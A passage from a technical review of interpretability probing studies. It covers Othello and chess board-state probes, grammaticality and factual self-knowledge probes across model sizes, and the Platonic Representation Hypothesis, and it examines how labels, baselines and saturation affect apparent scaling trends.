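| 8B | 59.4 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| 14B | 63.4 | 29.8 | 2.2 |
| 30B | 73.2 | 35.2 | 0.8 |
| 235B | 86.5 | 52.5 | 2.8 |

Accuracy on countries and provinces improves with each increase in model size, while accuracy on cities stays near zero. These results come from the models' outputs rather than from probes, so they can't confirm what the activations contain, but they are what we would expect if size mainly improves coarse placement. Near-zero city accuracy isn't a fixed limit of language models, since Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 23 per cent.

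Without extra training, current mid-sized models are weak at describing locations within a single city. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 9 to 20 billion parameters to describe given locations in Los Angeles and London. Before fine-tuning, two did worse than descriptions drawn at random from the training set, and the third did only slightly better.

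A transformer can learn an accurate city map when its training data provide one. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout from a model trained on Manhattan predicted the latitude and longitude of unseen street intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988. The same readout from an untrained copy of the network scored 0.53 and 0.47, so only about half of the trained model's score came from learning the streets. Llama-2's low scores on New York's schools and bridges are therefore probably due more to how rarely its training text mentions their locations than to its number of parameters.

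## Board positions in Othello and chess models

Researchers train small transformers only on lists of Othello or chess moves. The rules determine the exact position after every move, so the probe's labels contain no errors and its maximum possible score is 1. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommends chess for this reason. With place names, the maximum is unknown because nobody can say how well a perfect reader of the name could do. Static word vectors are a strong baseline for places but offer little for board positions, though other simple predictors can still do well.

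### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game. The list of moves records only where each disc was placed, so working out the colour of a square requires tracking the flips.

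Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT solely to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model is an 8-layer transformer with about 25 million parameters and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can move, since the four central squares are full from the start. When Garg tested the released model on 1,000 random games, it predicted a legal move in 99.94 per cent of positions.

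Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. They concluded that the network stores the board nonlinearly, because nonlinear probes did well on these labels and linear probes did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. On the same network, this raised the linear probe's accuracy at its best layer from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent. A nonlinear probe reached 98.7 per cent with the original labels.

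The labels matter this much because colour is a product of two things. For an occupied square, let $r$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The colour is then $c = rt$, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe that reads $r$ and $t$ computes

$$ar + bt + d$$

and answers "black" when the result is positive. The two cases with a black disc give $a + b + d$ and $-a - b + d$, which add up to $2d$. The two cases with a white disc give $a - b + d$ and $-a + b + d$, which also add up to $2d$. The first pair should both be positive and the second pair both negative, which is impossible. A network can therefore hold $r$ and $t$ perfectly while a linear probe for colour fails. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two.

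A score of 75 per cent is close to what a probe would get if it could not tell the two colours apart. Averaged over a game, about 46 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$.

### A floor that ignores flips

Garg measured how much of the board a predictor can get right without working out any flips. For each square, the predictor receives whether anyone has played there, which player did and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour, so the gap between the predictor's accuracy and 100% is due entirely to flips. He then trained his own linear probes on Othello-GPT with both sets of labels.

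| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% |

The shares are calculated from unrounded scores. The probe does worse than a record of who played where when its labels are black and white, but it recovers nearly everything that the flips add to that record when its labels are relative.

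The 0.80 comes from a nonlinear predictor, which may have an advantage over the first probe. Garg also fitted a linear predictor, which scored 0.76, still above the probe. He then gave a linear probe both the placement record and the activations. For black and white labels, its accuracy was 0.767, against 0.768 for the placement record alone, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use. For relative labels, adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989.

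The result depends on which floor the researcher chooses. A predictor that receives only the square's position and the move number scores 0.62. Above that floor, the black and white probe recovers 33 per cent of the headroom, so its score of 0.745 looks like a partly successful reading of the board. A floor that approximated the flips with a rule of thumb would be above 0.80 and would reduce the 92 per cent.

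Untrained networks don't give a reliable baseline for probe accuracy. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe scored at most 37 per cent on an untrained network, which is worse than always answering "empty". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes scored about 74 per cent on an untrained network.

A probe's score also depends on how much data it is trained on. Garg's nonlinear probe scored only 0.892 on the black and white labels, compared with the 98.7 per cent that Nanda and colleagues report. He had about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original work used, and treats his scores as lower bounds. A comparison of models of different sizes would need to use the same number of positions per square for each model.

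### Deeper Othello models

Garg analysed a single released model, so his results don't directly show the effect of size. The most useful Othello experiment on size is in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), for which Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained models with 1 to 8 layers on more than 20 million random games. The smallest model, with one layer and one attention head (the component that passes information between positions in the sequence), predicted legal moves 94.9 per cent of the time. The best model reached 99.9 per cent.

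They published exact probe scores for each layer of the eight-layer model under both sets of labels. The last column adds the share of headroom recovered above Garg's floor of 0.81. This share is approximate because the floor comes from a different set of games.

| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty | Share of headroom, mine and yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 52% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 73% |
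| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 85% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 91% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

The layers in the table all belong to one network, but Hazineh and colleagues found that probe accuracy at a given layer was similar whatever the model's total depth. First-layer probes, for instance, were about equally accurate in models with one, four and eight layers. The table therefore roughly indicates the last-layer accuracy of shallower models, which would be about 91 per cent with one layer, 98 per cent with four and 99.5 per cent with eight.

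On black and white labels, the same three models would score about 76, 76 and 75 per cent. A researcher using these labels would report no trend or a slight decline, while one using the other labels would report that deeper models track the board better. The first researcher's mistake would be hard to notice, because 75 per cent is well above the 46 per cent from always answering "empty".

The choice of labels could also create an apparent trend with scale. Suppose a larger model also stored each disc's colour as a separate direction. Probe accuracy on black and white labels would jump from 75 per cent to nearly 100, even though the model tracked the board no better than a smaller one that stored only "mine" and "yours". A forecaster could easily mistake this for a sudden new ability. Comparing studies that use different labels carries a similar risk, and practice still varies. *Verification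 of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a study of chess models, uses absolute labels, as Li and colleagues did.

A simple remedy is to train separate probes on positions with White to move and positions with Black to move. Within each group of positions, $t$ is constant, so "mine" always means the same colour and the two labellings are equivalent.

Small and large models also differ in how they respond to interventions, which probe accuracy does not measure. Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's moves by adding the probe's directions to its activations. Hazineh and colleagues' interventions changed the moves of a four-layer model but not those of one-layer models.

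Yuan and Søgaard varied size more widely, but instead of probe accuracy they measured how often a model's top prediction was an illegal move. They trained seven families of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama-2. Within each family, they trained small, medium and large versions on 20,000 games, and the error rate fell as size increased. The pattern between families is less clear than they suggest. Among models trained from scratch on 20,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal predictions 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.4 per cent for Mistral, 35.4 per cent for Llama-2 and 37.8 per cent for Qwen2.5, all of which the paper counts among the large models.

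The amount of training data had a much larger effect. GPT-2's error rate fell from 49.2 per cent with 2,000 random games to 10.4 per cent with 2 million. With the full dataset, under 0.1 per cent of predictions were illegal in all seven families, so the legality of single moves no longer distinguishes small models from large ones.

### Two chess models and their playing strength

In chess, a model's capability can be measured by how well it plays, which gives a wider range than whether its moves are legal. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess, given as plain text one character at a time. He then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece, with separate probes for White's and Black's moves.

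| | 8 layers, 25M parameters | 16 layers, 50M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Squares classified correctly | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Same probe, untrained network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Player skill classified correctly | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Same probe, untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Score against Stockfish 16, level 0 | 46% | 64% |

Stockfish is a chess program whose lowest level plays at roughly 1,300 Elo, a standard rating of playing strength. In the last row, a draw counts as half a win.

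This is a cleaner comparison of model sizes than the Llama-2 one. Both models trained on the same games for the same number of passes, and both have activations of 512 numbers, so their probes are the same size. However, the larger model has twice as many layers from which to take the best score. With only two models and one training run each, the result shows only the direction in which accuracy changes with size.

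The larger model scores 18 percentage points higher against Stockfish than the smaller one, while its probe is half a point more accurate. That half point more than halves the probe's errors, from an average of 0.58 wrong squares per 64-square board (99.1 per cent accuracy) to 0.26 (99.6 per cent). This could be part of why the larger model plays better, but it could also choose better moves from an equally accurate board, and comparing only two models can't separate these explanations. In a breakdown by type of square, nine of the thirteen probe scores are higher for the larger model, one is the same and three are slightly lower.

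The smaller model's probe accuracy peaked at layer 6, while the larger model's didn't reach a similar level until layer 12. Comparing the two at layer 6 would have reversed the result, suggesting that the larger model tracks the board less well. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their networks, so comparing at the same relative depth works here. In Hazineh and colleagues' Othello models, however, probes at the same absolute layer gave similar scores. Since a fixed rule for choosing the layer can suit one set of models and distort the results for another, it is safest to report accuracy at every layer.

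Probes for player skill have more room to improve than probes for board positions. Karvonen trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050, using positions from turns 25 to 35. The smaller model's probe closes 62 per cent of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score, and the larger model's closes 69 per cent. The highest achievable score must be below 100 per cent, because strong players sometimes make weak moves and weak players sometimes make strong ones. Nobody knows how far below, so player skill lacks the main advantage of board games as a test, which is a ceiling that follows from the rules.

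### Saturated probes

Once a small model's probe scores 0.99, a larger model's probe can score at most 0.01 higher, and a difference that small is hard to distinguish from differences between the probes themselves. On Othello-GPT, with labels relative to the player to move, Garg's linear probe scored 0.986. Cao, Hindupur and Ba's probes in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) scored between 0.994 and 0.995 in the later layers, and Nanda and colleagues' probe scored 0.996. All three results should be for the same network, but they differ by up to 0.010, twice the difference between Karvonen's two chess models.

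Sampling noise could also hide a real gain of 0.005, because Garg's 95 per cent interval, from about 200 test games, runs from 0.981 to 0.990. More test games would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the effect of differences in how researchers trained their probes. An error rate can in principle keep halving for as long as models improve, but it is useful only if the probe contributes much less error than the model does.

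The accuracy of a board probe is a poor measure of capability for forecasters because even a 25-million-parameter network scores close to the maximum. Games against Stockfish leave more room to measure improvement, since a chess model that beats one level can then play the next.

### Harder targets

Probing for changes in the board position, instead of the position itself, also leaves little room for scores to improve. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Because few discs flip on any move, they scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of flagged discs that had flipped with the share of flipped discs that the probe found. The score rose across the layers from 75 to 97 out of 100.

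Probe accuracy has more room to improve for rule violations. Cao and colleagues took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move in each with an illegal one: a move onto an occupied square, a move that encloses no opposing discs, or a move that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activation at the altered move distinguished legal from illegal moves with an accuracy of 0.890, where chance is 0.5. When the probe also classified which rule the move broke, its accuracy was 0.776, where chance is 0.25. The activation also tends to change by less than usual around an illegal move. A detector based on this, which needs no labelled examples of illegal moves, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time.

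These scores may not rise as a model learns the rules better. The probe did worst on moves onto occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, although board probes on the same network distinguish occupied from empty squares almost perfectly, so the activations before the move contain the information needed to detect the violation. Two factors probably lower the score. First, one linear probe has to cover all 60 squares, and whether a move is legal depends on the combination of square and board. Second, the altered games are unlike any in training, where no square appears twice. Either factor could make a larger model score higher or lower. These probes also need their own baseline, since squares near the centre fill up early and a predictor given only the square and the move number would probably beat chance.

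*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted small decision trees that predict an individual neuron's activity from the board state. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers, the trees reached an $R^2$ above 0.7. The share of such neurons could be compared across model sizes, but it might well fall in a better model if its neurons follow rules too long for a small tree to represent.

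Researchers can also make the task harder while keeping the probe simple. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains single networks on several variants of the game. Linear probes for whether a square is mine, yours or empty still work, but they are less accurate than in networks trained on one variant. Training models of different sizes on many variants might therefore keep probe accuracy in the small models below the ceiling, without changing the labels or the floor. For chess, *Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides 10 million games for comparing how well different architectures track the exact board.

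Some of the harder tests use a model's predicted moves instead of a probe. Yuan and Søgaard tested their models on predicting two moves in a row instead of one. After training from scratch on the full set of random games, GPT-2 failed 5.2 per cent of the time and Mistral 3.0 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for both on single moves. Cao and colleagues describe a stricter test by Vafa and colleagues, who checked whether a model treats two move orders that lead to the same board as the same position. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test because it predicted a move after one order of opening moves and rejected it after the other.

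## Grammar and factual self-knowledge probes across many model sizes

Two chess models or three Llama-2 models can show whether a probe score rises or falls with size, but not how much individual models vary around that trend. Studies of grammar cover many more models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters for whether a sentence is grammatical. Nine of the models are from Pythia, five from OLMo, four each from GPT-2 and Qwen3, and three from Llama 3. The results allow an estimate of the scatter around the trend, but they can't show whether larger models hold more information about places or dates, because grammaticality is a property of sentences, not of the world.

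### When a grammar probe counts as successful

The test sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each set covers one kind of error, and a typical pair is "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim used a mass-mean probe, which is simpler than a regression. It takes the average activation of the grammatical training sentences, $\mu_1$, and subtracts the average for the ungrammatical ones, $\mu_0$:

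$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

The probe classifies a new sentence with centred activation $x$ as grammatical if $\theta^\top x > 0$. The activation always comes from the last layer and, in the main experiment, from the punctuation mark that ends the sentence.

They trained the probe on 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets. They repeated this 100 times with different training samples and compared the results with those of null probes, which were trained on shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful on a set if its average accuracy was at least 5 percentage points above the null probes' and the difference was statistically significant. They based the 5-point margin on a control in which probes read the word just before the error, where neither sentence contains an error yet. Those probes scored between 2.62 points below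 the null and 1.65 points above it.

Success rates ranged from 13.4 per cent for the smallest Pythia model (9 of 67 sets) to 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B (63 sets). That Pythia model is an outlier, since probes on every other model succeeded on at least 27 sets.

Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so a probe might detect low probability instead of bad grammar. To check, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's accuracy fell by more than 3.19 points, and the smallest models were the only ones in which many previously successful probes failed. Removing the influence of probability would therefore, if anything, make the trend with model size slightly steeper.

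The fixed number of training sentences is a more worrying source of bias. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits probe error jointly to the number of labels $D$ and the number of parameters $N$, and its label term depends only on $D\sqrt{N}$. A probe on a model with four times the parameters would then need half as many labels to get equally close to its ceiling. If the same law held for grammar, 1,600 sentences would help a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model as much as about 50,000 would help one on a 14-million-parameter model, so the size trend would partly reflect how quickly the probes learn. The effect may be smaller here because mass-mean probes have little to fit, but repeating the study with more sentences would be an easy check.

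### Three summaries of the same probes

Li and Kim summarise each model by its success rate, its average accuracy over all 67 sets, and its average accuracy over the successful sets only. All three rise with the logarithm of the parameter count, though this wasn't guaranteed. In the invented example below, the larger model does better on 60 of the 67 sets and worse on none.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
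|---|---|---|
| 30 easy sets | 65% | 67% |
| 30 harder sets | 50% (fail) | 56% (succeed) |
| 7 hardest sets | 50% (fail) | 50% (fail) |
| Success rate | 45% | 90% |
| Average accuracy, all sets | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| Average accuracy, successful sets | 65.0% | 61.5% |

The success rate doubles, the overall average barely changes, and accuracy on successful sets falls because the newly successful sets have only just passed the threshold and have low scores. The same effect pulls down larger models' average on successful sets in the real data, yet Li and Kim found that this average rises. This is fairly good evidence that larger models separate some kinds of error better, as well as separating more kinds.

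More of the gain probably comes from additional kinds of error becoming decodable than from higher accuracy on the successful sets. Accuracy on failed sets stays near 50 per cent, so a model with success rate $s$ and accuracy $a$ on its successful sets has an overall average of about $50 + s(a - 50)$. If $s$ rises from 27 to 63 of the 67 sets and $a$ from 60 to 67 per cent, the average rises by 12 points. The change in $s$ alone would add 5.4 points and the change in $a$ alone 2.8, with the rest due to both changing together. The starting 60 per cent is a guess, but $a$ has little room to vary, because a set needs roughly 55 per cent to count as successful and the five strongest models averaged only 66.6 per cent on English.

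For forecasting, the success rate can barely rise further, with only four sets left for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy is still far from 100 per cent. The low accuracy partly reflects the simple probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, generally got higher accuracies with logistic regression, though their ungrammatical sentences were ordinary sentences with words inserted, deleted or shuffled.

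The choice of summary can also change which model scores highest. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probes models for a writer's language proficiency. The best probe for each model generally improves with model size. When scores are averaged over all layers, however, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scores higher than one with 8 billion. Leaving out one type of probe that performs badly puts the larger model ahead by 0.002. On texts unlike the training texts, the highest-scoring model varies irregularly from layer to layer.

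### Scatter within and between families

In a second experiment, Li and Kim used the 40 BLiMP sets that mark where each sentence goes wrong. They trained a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, for 1,600 combinations per model. Success rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for the smallest Pythia model to 94.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Parameter count accounted for 59.0 per cent of the variation between models (r = 0.77) when the probe read the final punctuation mark, and 51.5 per cent (r = 0.72) when it read the word that breaks the rule.

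The five models with the best combination of success rate and accuracy were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The three largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, were not among them, even though Qwen3-14B had the highest success rate in the first experiment. Pythia-6.9B was also not among them, although it is almost the same size as the two OLMo models.

Within families, the trend seems to hold among small models and weaken among large ones. Llama-3.2-1B has middling scores, and its two larger relatives are both in the top five. But OLMo-2-7B ranks above OLMo-2-13B, and Qwen3-4B ranks above Qwen3-14B. These reversals may be small, but the top-five list doesn't show their size.

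The slope across all 25 models probably overstates the effect of size, because the larger models also tend to have been trained on more text. The six smallest models all belong to Pythia or GPT-2. Of the nine models with at least 3 billion parameters, seven belong to Llama 3, OLMo or Qwen3, which were trained on trillions of tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia.

Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on five other languages. Among the top five models, success rates fell only slightly for the Llama models but drastically for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

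### How far a new model could fall from the line

The second experiment's figures give a rough estimate of how well parameter count predicts a new model's success rate. The 25 rates span 87 percentage points. The range of 25 values from a bell-shaped distribution is typically about 3.9 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here is about 22 points. A line that explains 59 per cent of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of $22 \times \sqrt{0.41}$, or about 14 points. For a new mid-sized model, the 95 per cent prediction interval is therefore about 30 points either side of the line.

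The line rises by about 22 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, assuming it was fitted to the logarithm of size. It puts the smallest Pythia model at about 12 per cent (measured at 7.8) and Llama-3.1-8B at about 73 per cent (measured at 94.4). A single model can therefore miss the line by about 21 points, roughly the gain from a tenfold increase in size. A model with ten times the parameters of another still has about a one in seven chance of having the lower success rate. With twice the parameters, the chance is more than one in three. These odds treat each model's error as independent. Models from the same family probably share part of their error, so predictions within a family should be somewhat more reliable.

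As with the Llama-2 scores, a straight line can't hold indefinitely. This one reaches 100 per cent at roughly 130 billion parameters.

Language scores show similar scatter when tests use the text that models write, which suggests that the probes are not the main cause of the scatter. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explains about 50 per cent of the variance in linguistic competence but 81 per cent of the variance in factual knowledge stored in the model, and the slope for factual knowledge is twice as steep. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise finds that factual recall follows size closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.794 across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. Model families also differ in that study, with Llama models consistently above the common trend line.

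Scatter makes it harder to forecast a probe score from model size, but it could be informative if models above the line are also better at something else. Li and Kim partly compare the probe with the models' own probabilities. For each sentence pair, they checked whether the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher and whether the model gave it a higher probability. The probe picked the right sentence up to 13.4 points less often than the probabilities did in small models, and up to 6.9 points more often in large ones. This difference correlates with log parameter count at 0.79. The probe therefore picks up something that the probabilities miss, though nobody has shown that it predicts other abilities.

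### Factual self-knowledge in Pythia

Comparing models within one family removes most of the differences in training text. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) used probes on four Pythia models to predict whether each model would recall a fact correctly. They gave each model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of birth for the player Youri Djorkaeff is", and probed the last token's activation before the model answered.

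The labels depend on the model. A fact counts as "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens are among the model's 500 most probable tokens than among the least probable 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse is true. This definition of knowledge is generous, since a correct name could rank 400th on the model's list and still count as known. "Self-awareness" here means only that a probe can tell known facts from forgotten ones.

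The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random known fact above a random forgotten one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Pythia model | Test accuracy | Test baseline | Gain, test | Gain, training | AUC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.842 |
| 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.857 |
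| 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.111 | 0.846 |

Tamoyan and colleagues plot the gain in accuracy over a baseline. The gain grows with every step in size, and they conclude that larger models develop more robust representations. But from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy falls slightly, and the gain grows only because the baseline falls faster. They call the baseline random, but it closely matches the score from always giving the more common answer. For small models, most of the facts are labelled "forgotten", so always giving that answer is right about 80 per cent of the time. Fewer facts have that label for larger models, so the same answer is right less often.

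AUC doesn't depend on the share of known facts, and it is flat from 1.4 billion parameters up. If the probe separated known from forgotten facts equally well in the three larger models, with an AUC of 0.845 and bell-shaped scores in each group, its accuracy at the best cut-off would beat the three baselines by 0.042, 0.071 and 0.116. The measured gains were 0.028, 0.081 and 0.120. Almost all the growth in these gains above 1.4 billion parameters could therefore come from the changing mix of labels. AUC mainly improves between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, rising from near chance to 0.842, but the study tested no models between those sizes.

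The paper also reports that model size helps more on test facts than on training facts, and cites this as evidence of better generalisation. The evidence is weak, because the test gain is larger only at 12 billion parameters, and only by 0.009. Accuracy at that size is slightly lower on the test facts (0.794 against 0.798), and the gain is larger only because the test baseline happens to be 0.013 lower.

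Two Gemma 2 models from Google show the same artefact in reverse. From 2 to 9 billion parameters, the gain falls from 0.311 to 0.265, while accuracy rises from 0.820 to 0.829 and AUC from 0.896 to 0.903. The smaller Gemma model also has a higher AUC than the Pythia model with six times as many parameters, so model family again matters more than size here, though each model has its own labels.

The baseline may be too low. In the smaller Gemma model, 67 per cent of the facts about films count as known, but only 31 per cent of those about football players do. A rule that used only the type of subject (player, film, city or song) would be right 65 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 51 per cent. The probe on that model separates known from forgotten facts within each of the four types, so it captures more than the type. Measuring how much more, and whether that amount grows with model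 size, would require using the type-only rule as the baseline for every model.

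## Similarity between language and vision models as both improve

A probe can only measure a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled, while a similarity score needs no labels, only shared inputs or matched pairs of inputs. Huh and colleagues used such scores to argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". This is a broader trend than any single probe could reveal.

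### The hypothesis and its precursors

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, because both are partial records of the same world. According to the hypothesis, as models grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, they should capture more of that world, so their representations should become more similar.

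Earlier evidence came from model stitching. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a small trained layer (a linear map plus a constant). If the combined network still works, the two networks represent images in compatible ways at the join. The combined network worked even when one of the originals had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of scenes. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels were also compatible with networks trained on labels. They described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way, named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike.

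The Platonic hypothesis also claims that successful networks share a model of reality. This is harder to test than convergence itself, because a rising similarity score is evidence that models are converging but not of what they are converging on. Two models could also resemble each other because they have the same blind spots, for instance if their photographs and captions came from the same kinds of website.

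### Stronger vision models resemble each other more

Kornblith and colleagues found that, among networks trained on one set of small images, larger networks were more alike than smaller ones. Huh and colleagues later tested 78 much more varied vision models. To measure each model's competence, they trained a linear probe on its activations for each of the 19 image-classification tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. They counted a task as solved if the model's probe reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78 models.

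They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and calculated the average similarity within each group. They measured similarity using mutual kNN with $k = 10$ on 1,000 photographs of places, which were not part of the benchmark. Models that solved more tasks were more alike, while the weak models varied widely.

The result relates more to how well the models perform than to how large they are. The collection contains 17 vision transformers, from tiny to giant, and 61 ResNets, an older type of network. Of the ResNets, 49 have the same small design, and 56 learned from various realistic and synthetic image sets. The weak groups therefore probably contain many small networks with unusual training data, and the strong groups many transformers trained on large collections of ordinary photographs. If so, architecture and data could account for much of the pattern.

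Some of the similarity may also follow from how competence is defined. If linear probes can separate the same 19 sets of classes in two models, both models must keep those classes apart, which limits how differently they can arrange images. Huh and colleagues include a similar argument among their explanations for convergence, but here it also means that similarity and competence are not fully independent measurements.

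### Language models compared with vision models

A language model can't process a photograph, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. They calculated mutual kNN with $k = 10$, comparing each image's 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. If a photograph of a lighthouse has another lighthouse among its nearest images, and the second photograph's caption is also among the nearest to the first's, that counts as one shared neighbour.

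The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in one of four ways: naming the object in a picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture (MAE), learning from unlabeled pictures (DINOv2), or matching pictures to captions (CLIP). Only the CLIP models had learned from matched pictures and text.

Similarity between language and vision models rose roughly linearly with the language model's score, measured as 1 minus bits-per-byte on 4 million tokens of web text. Better vision models also resembled language models more. CLIP resembled them most, as expected from its training on captions. Its similarity fell after further training to classify images, so specialising a model for one task can lower its similarity score.

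The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the language model and the vision model shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain.

The highest achievable score is unknown and could be far below 1, so a score of 0.16 may leave less room for growth than it seems to. A caption such as "the town hall in 1920" omits most of what the photograph contains, so many neighbours would differ even between two perfect models. The straight-line trend must also end, because bits-per-byte can't fall below the unpredictability of the text itself.

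Several choices in the method affect the strength of the trend. Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's activations over all tokens of the caption, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They cut off extreme activation values at the 95th percentile. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best score, which favours deeper models. These choices are defensible, but at least one alternative gave a much weaker signal, as CKA did before the switch to mutual kNN.

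### What HellaSwag and GSM8K add for a forecaster

Huh and colleagues also plotted language models' similarity to DINOv2 against their scores on two benchmarks, using newer families such as Llama 3, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage, rose linearly with similarity. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, stayed low over much of the similarity range and then rose sharply.

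The HellaSwag result sounds like what a forecaster needs, since measuring similarity requires no test questions. But similarity itself rises linearly with language-modelling score. Write $s$ for similarity, $q$ for language-modelling score and $b$ for the benchmark score. If

$$s \approx \alpha + \beta q \quad\text{and}\quad b \approx \gamma + \delta s, \quad\text{then}\quad b \approx (\gamma + \delta\alpha) + \delta\beta\, q .$$

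The benchmark score is then also linear in $q$, so similarity doesn't help predict HellaSwag performance unless models that are more similar to vision models than their language-modelling score predicts also do better on HellaSwag than that score predicts. The plots show each model's language-modelling rank by colour, but Huh and colleagues don't report whether this is the case.

For GSM8K, the most useful thing to forecast would be where the sharp rise begins, but a smooth predictor can't locate that point until some models have passed it. The rise may also come largely from how the test is scored. Suppose a problem takes five steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and only a correct final answer counts. The model then solves the problem with probability $p^5$. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of problems solved rises from 3 to 17 per cent, and at 0.9 it reaches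 59 per cent. Any measure that improves steadily with $p$, including training loss, would produce the same bent curve when plotted against the benchmark, so the curve is not evidence that similarity has a special connection to mathematical ability.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues derive their explanations from the way models are trained. Training looks for the function $f$ that minimises

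$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}\,[\mathcal{L}(f, x)] + \mathcal{R}(f), \qquad f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a training example, $\mathcal{R}$ is a penalty on complicated functions, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the network can represent. Each part could push models towards the same solution.

- **Many tasks.** Every training example and task rules out some representations. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that must do more have fewer ways to differ. Next-word prediction counts as many tasks at once, because predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some arithmetic.
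- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, a small network may be unable to express it, and different small networks settle for different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution and find it.
- **Bias towards simple solutions.** A large network can also compute the same outputs in many more ways, so capacity alone might make models less alike inside. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple solutions even without an explicit penalty, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

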